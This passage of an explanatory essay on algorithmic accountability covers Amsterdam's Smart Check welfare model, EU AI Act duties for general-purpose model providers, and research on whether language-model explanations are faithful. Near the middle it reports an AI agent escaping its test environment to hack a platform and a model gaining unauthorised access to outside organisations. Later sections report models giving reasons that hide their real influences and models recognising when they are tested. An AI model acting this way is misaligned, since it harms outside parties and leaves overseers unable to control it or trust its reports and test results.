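The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Judging by the figures, investigators found grounds for investigation in about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. So even if the city had brought the second measure down to 13.7 per cent for both groups, the third would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones.

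The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants with real problems in their applications and to non-Western applicants with nothing to investigate, and less weight to the other applicants. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew by the third measure. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

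### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases before the pilot. The journalists also report that the model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking the right people to investigate.

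The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The two accounts may be compatible on bias. For example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, it would have wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The accounts conflict on performance, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. The journalists' version is easier to check because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, while the platform gives no figures. But the journalists also write that the model had fully replaced the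 caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison on the same applications.

The cut-off probably caused at least part of the poor performance. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. A model trained on those cases overestimates the risk among applicants as a whole. If 7 per cent of applicants were really worth investigating, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split would correspond to a true probability of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised the cut-off. It is less clear what reversed the bias.

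In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping it, arguing that Smart Check had not proved useful enough to justify the risk. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

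### What readability achieved in Amsterdam

Because the model was readable and the city was open about it, outsiders could more easily argue about its details. The Participation Council, which represented people on benefits, objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the city removed age from the model. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. Parents in the childcare-benefits affair had no comparable way to examine or challenge the model used in their cases.

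But the city could not have found the bias from the curves alone. Nationality wasn't an input, so it had no curve, and the unequal treatment came about through other facts. The city discovered it by counting wrongly flagged people in each group, a test that works equally well on a black box. Using a readable model also could not fix the training data. The labels came from past investigators, whose judgements the city admitted were partly subjective, and any bias in them could pass into the curves.

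Openness didn't guarantee accurate information either. The government's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. The city made these claims before the pilot, and they were still in the entry after an update in September 2025, although the entry lists the model as out of use.

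Smart Check shows that a readable model can still be unfit for its task. This doesn't count against Rudin's third premise, because the city did not run a black box alongside Smart Check, and a black box trained on the same cases would have had the same labels. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

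The Participation Council objected mainly to the whole project rather than to any one input. It considered the project disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, it called on the city to drop the project. De Zwart later asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

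## Large general-purpose models: evaluation in place of explanation

Amsterdam could use a readable model because it trained its own, on a table with 15 inputs. An organisation that wants software to read letters, CVs or bank statements will usually build on a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. These models have billions of weights and no readable substitute, and the organisation using one did not train it.

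A language model receives text cut into short pieces, calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If someone asks it whether to grant a loan and why, it produces the recommendation and the reasons in the same way.

### One model inside many systems

Suppose the bank in the refused-loan example replaces its scoring software with an AI loan assistant. The assistant reads the application, payslips and account statements, then writes a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions and designed its interface, but rents the language model from a developer over the internet.

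Because the bank puts the assistant into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it will have to manage the assistant's risks and document its design and data, although most of what the assistant does happens inside a model the bank has never examined. A supermarket may be using the same model to sort CVs. If the model tends to treat temporary agency work as a sign of unreliability, that flaw can affect both the loans and the job applications, and neither the bank nor the supermarket can remove it from the model.

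The legislators responded by giving the model's developer separate duties. Article 25 also requires the bank and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs. But that article has been postponed, and a bank has little leverage over a developer with thousands of other customers.

### What the model's provider owes

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those whose models have "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

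| Duty | Who receives the result | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 53(1)(a) and Annex XI: technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design choices, training method, data, computing power, energy use, test results |
| Art. 53(1)(b) and Annex XII: information for firms that build on the model | Those firms, such as the bank | The model's capabilities and limitations, input formats, how to integrate it, type and origin of the training data |
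| Art. 53(1)(c) and (d): copyright | The public, for the summary | A copyright policy and a summary of the training content |
| Art. 55: systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave; reduction of risks; incident reports; cybersecurity |

None of these duties requires providers to explain why a model produced an output. The closest is an item in Annex XI on "the relevance of the different parameters", which also appears in the documentation rules for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models it applies only "as applicable". Article 55 mostly concerns how the model behaves when tested.

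The bank is entitled to less information than the authorities. Article 53 requires the developer to give it documents that provide a "good understanding" of what the model can and can't do, but the minimum list in Annex XII does not include test results. If the developer releases the model's weights under an open licence, it does not have to provide documents to the bank or the authorities unless the model has systemic risk. The bank could then run the model on its own computers and test it freely, but might not get the developer's help.

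### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form. It also gives developers 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, to answer requests for more information from firms that build on their model. This helps the bank, though the bank can ask only for what it needs to understand the model and meet its own duties.

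The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer must set levels of risk in advance, test the model against them, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasoning to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The Code therefore requires the developer to justify releasing the model, but not to explain why the model produced a particular output.

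It also makes particular people answerable for those decisions. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

Unfair lending is not among the four dangers. A model could pass every test of whether it helps with weapons and still give lower scores to applicants who work through an agency, so the bank would have to check for that itself.

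### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts to examine it.

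Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions under Article 55. More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests, according to *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News. That report gives the maximum fine as 7 per cent, but this is the Act's rate for banned practices.

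Two incidents in the summer were the first serious test. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

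Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

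It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Lawyers point out that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that it covers a model's whole lifecycle. Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the article binds only providers to which the Act applies, and an unreleased model may fall under the exemption. Her position is stronger if the company already sells the model, or if what it learned in the test is relevant to another model it sells.

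### The applicant's question

The woman applies to the bank again. The assistant recommends refusing her and writes that she has missed two payments and owes 30 per cent of her income. The loan officer agrees within a minute, and the woman asks why she was refused.

The developer's documents describe the model in general, so the bank cannot use them to answer her. If the assistant's recommendation was decisive, the GDPR requires the bank to answer. If it was not, Article 86 of the AI Act may require an answer once it applies. Sending her the assistant's paragraph might not satisfy the GDPR, under which an explanation must describe what the system "actually applied". The paragraph is clear, polite and specific, and both facts it gives about her are correct, but they may not be what produced the recommendation.

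### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers have tested whether a model's explanations reflect what influenced its answers by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The models also gave answers that matched social stereotypes and explained them without mentioning the stereotype.

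Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints to the answer into questions for two such models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

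Another method is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was not relying on what it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The results varied by task, and larger models often relied on their written reasoning less. A model probably needs its written steps more for a hard calculation than for a loan recommendation it could make straight away.

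In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Veldanda tested whether models explain decisions equally well to different groups. The study used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's name or other signs of gender, race, age or religion. Each scenario specified the decision, and five models explained it.

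In the study's main result, explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including tone, reading level and length, where the average gap was 30 words. This is weak evidence of bias, because the study measured the size of each gap regardless of its direction and tested whether it was above zero. Almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the answer, and the study did not compare two names from the same group. The results that record the direction of the gap are more informative.

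| Group, compared with | Words | Distinct reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Women, with men | +17.3 (significant) | +1.25 (significant) |
| Racial minorities, with white people | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older people, with younger | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims, with Christians | −14.2 | −1.55 (significant) |

Veldanda reports 25 such comparisons, of which four were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one. None of the four concerned race. The result for Muslims is worth following up, since a refused applicant who gets fewer reasons has less to contest, but it rests on only eight scenarios.

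More important for the bank, one of the measures also required the same models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and they did, apart from a handful of technical failures. A model that can write a convincing case for refusing a loan can usually write one for granting it, so a convincing paragraph is poor evidence of why the assistant recommended refusal.

### How the bank could answer her

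The bank can treat the assistant's paragraph as a hypothesis and test it. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the bank runs several versions of her application 100 times each. The results might look like this.

| Version of her application | Recommendations to refuse |
|---|---|
| As she sent it | 94 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 90 |
| Debts of 20 per cent of income instead of 30 | 87 |
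| Paid directly by her employer instead of through an agency | 12 |

On these figures, the reasons in the paragraph hardly mattered. She would probably have got the loan if her employer had paid her directly. The bank may be embarrassed to tell her this, and it should consider whether it wants to refuse people because their employer doesn't pay them directly.

The test reveals only the influences that the bank thinks to vary. SHAP would not reliably list them all either, because the input is pages of text in which the effect of each word depends on the others. The bank also needs the version of the model that assessed her. If the developer has since replaced it, a new test would examine a different model. The bank should therefore run the main variations when it makes the decision, or insist in its contract on continued access to old versions.

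The bank could also use the language model only to fill in a table of facts, as the supermarket's supplier could with CVs, and then calculate the score with a short points formula. A clerk can check the table against the applicant's payslips, and the formula gives the exact reasons for the score. The bank would lose anything useful the model might have found in the rest of her file, but the agency penalty also came from there.

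### Looking inside the model

The bank could rely more on the assistant if researchers could read a model's reasons directly from its calculations, which is the aim of interpretability research. The standard view has long been that a single neuron, one of a network's small units of calculation, responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the model's activity into "features" that each stand for roughly one concept, and then trace how the features affect one another.

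In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. They could tell that this description was wrong only because they had examined the calculation itself.

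The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding a single case took a few hours even when the prompt was only tens of words long. The woman's application, payslips and account statements are much longer, running to many pages.

Some researchers have turned to more modest aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully to working on practical safety problems where it could measure progress.

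Tools that only partly explain a model can serve as an additional check, but they are a poor basis for a legal explanation because they can miss the factor that decided the case. A bank that rents its model also normally cannot access the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the developer to run these tools.

### Tests that a model may recognise

If nobody can explain a model fully, trust in it depends on tests, but the model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it otherwise would, so the results may be a poor guide to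 its behaviour in real use.

If a model behaves well in each of 1,000 safety tests, the results, taken at face value, make it unlikely (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level) that it misbehaves more than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the model detected signs of a test in 900 of them, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it detects none, and they are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 3 per cent. This is the pessimistic reading, because a model that detects signs of a test may not behave differently.

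This problem affects the bank's own test less, because 100 copies of an ordinary loan application resemble the model's normal work. The tests that Article 55 requires for dangers such as loss of control are much harder to disguise as normal use.

### The advisers' call for independent evaluation

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026) is a joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. It argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) sums up the advice in four points: keep the rules strong, match the pace of deployment to the danger, and build both independent capacity to evaluate models and a system for safety and continuous learning.

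The third point goes furthest beyond current practice. The advisers want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. Developers now run most of the tests themselves and, under the Code, choose the outside evaluators. Providers of high-risk systems likewise choose and pay the bodies that assess them, which creates the same risk of leniency. The AI Office has held a workshop on what would make an evaluator qualified and independent, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

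The Commission can also evaluate models itself, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 outside experts supports it and contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. A unit of this size can examine a few models thoroughly but could not repeat every developer's tests for every new version, so most evaluation will stay with the developers unless the EU spends much more.

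### The case against heavier duties

Some technology companies say the EU's rules are already outdated. If so, more detailed duties would become outdated even faster. Virkkunen replies that the Act allows for new developments because it requires risk assessment, outside experts and continued monitoring rather than particular tests. That is a fair defence of the existing duties and a reason to be wary of adding narrower ones. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

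Cost is a more serious objection. Evaluation has large fixed costs, which a company the size of Google can absorb more easily than a European start-up. Heavier duties could therefore entrench the foreign developers that the advisers want Europe to depend on less. Article 55 reduces this risk by covering only the most capable models, but a European company that caught up with the leaders would have to comply just as its costs were rising.

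Critics can also argue that the duties would fall on the wrong company. A developer can't foresee every use of its model, while the bank knows its applicants, has records of past loans and can test the assistant on both. This argument is persuasive for unfair lending, but much less so for cyberattacks or loss of control, where the harm may come from the model itself and no bank could detect it. A bank also can't repair a flaw it finds in a rented model.

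The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the advisers ask first for effective enforcement of existing law and accept that lower-risk applications may progress more rapidly. A modest change to Annex XII would fit both positions and help the bank. The annex could require developers to pass on the results of relevant tests they have already run, such as error rates by language or differences between groups, and to leave out anything that would help an attacker. Developers would not have to run new tests, and the bank would know where to start its own.
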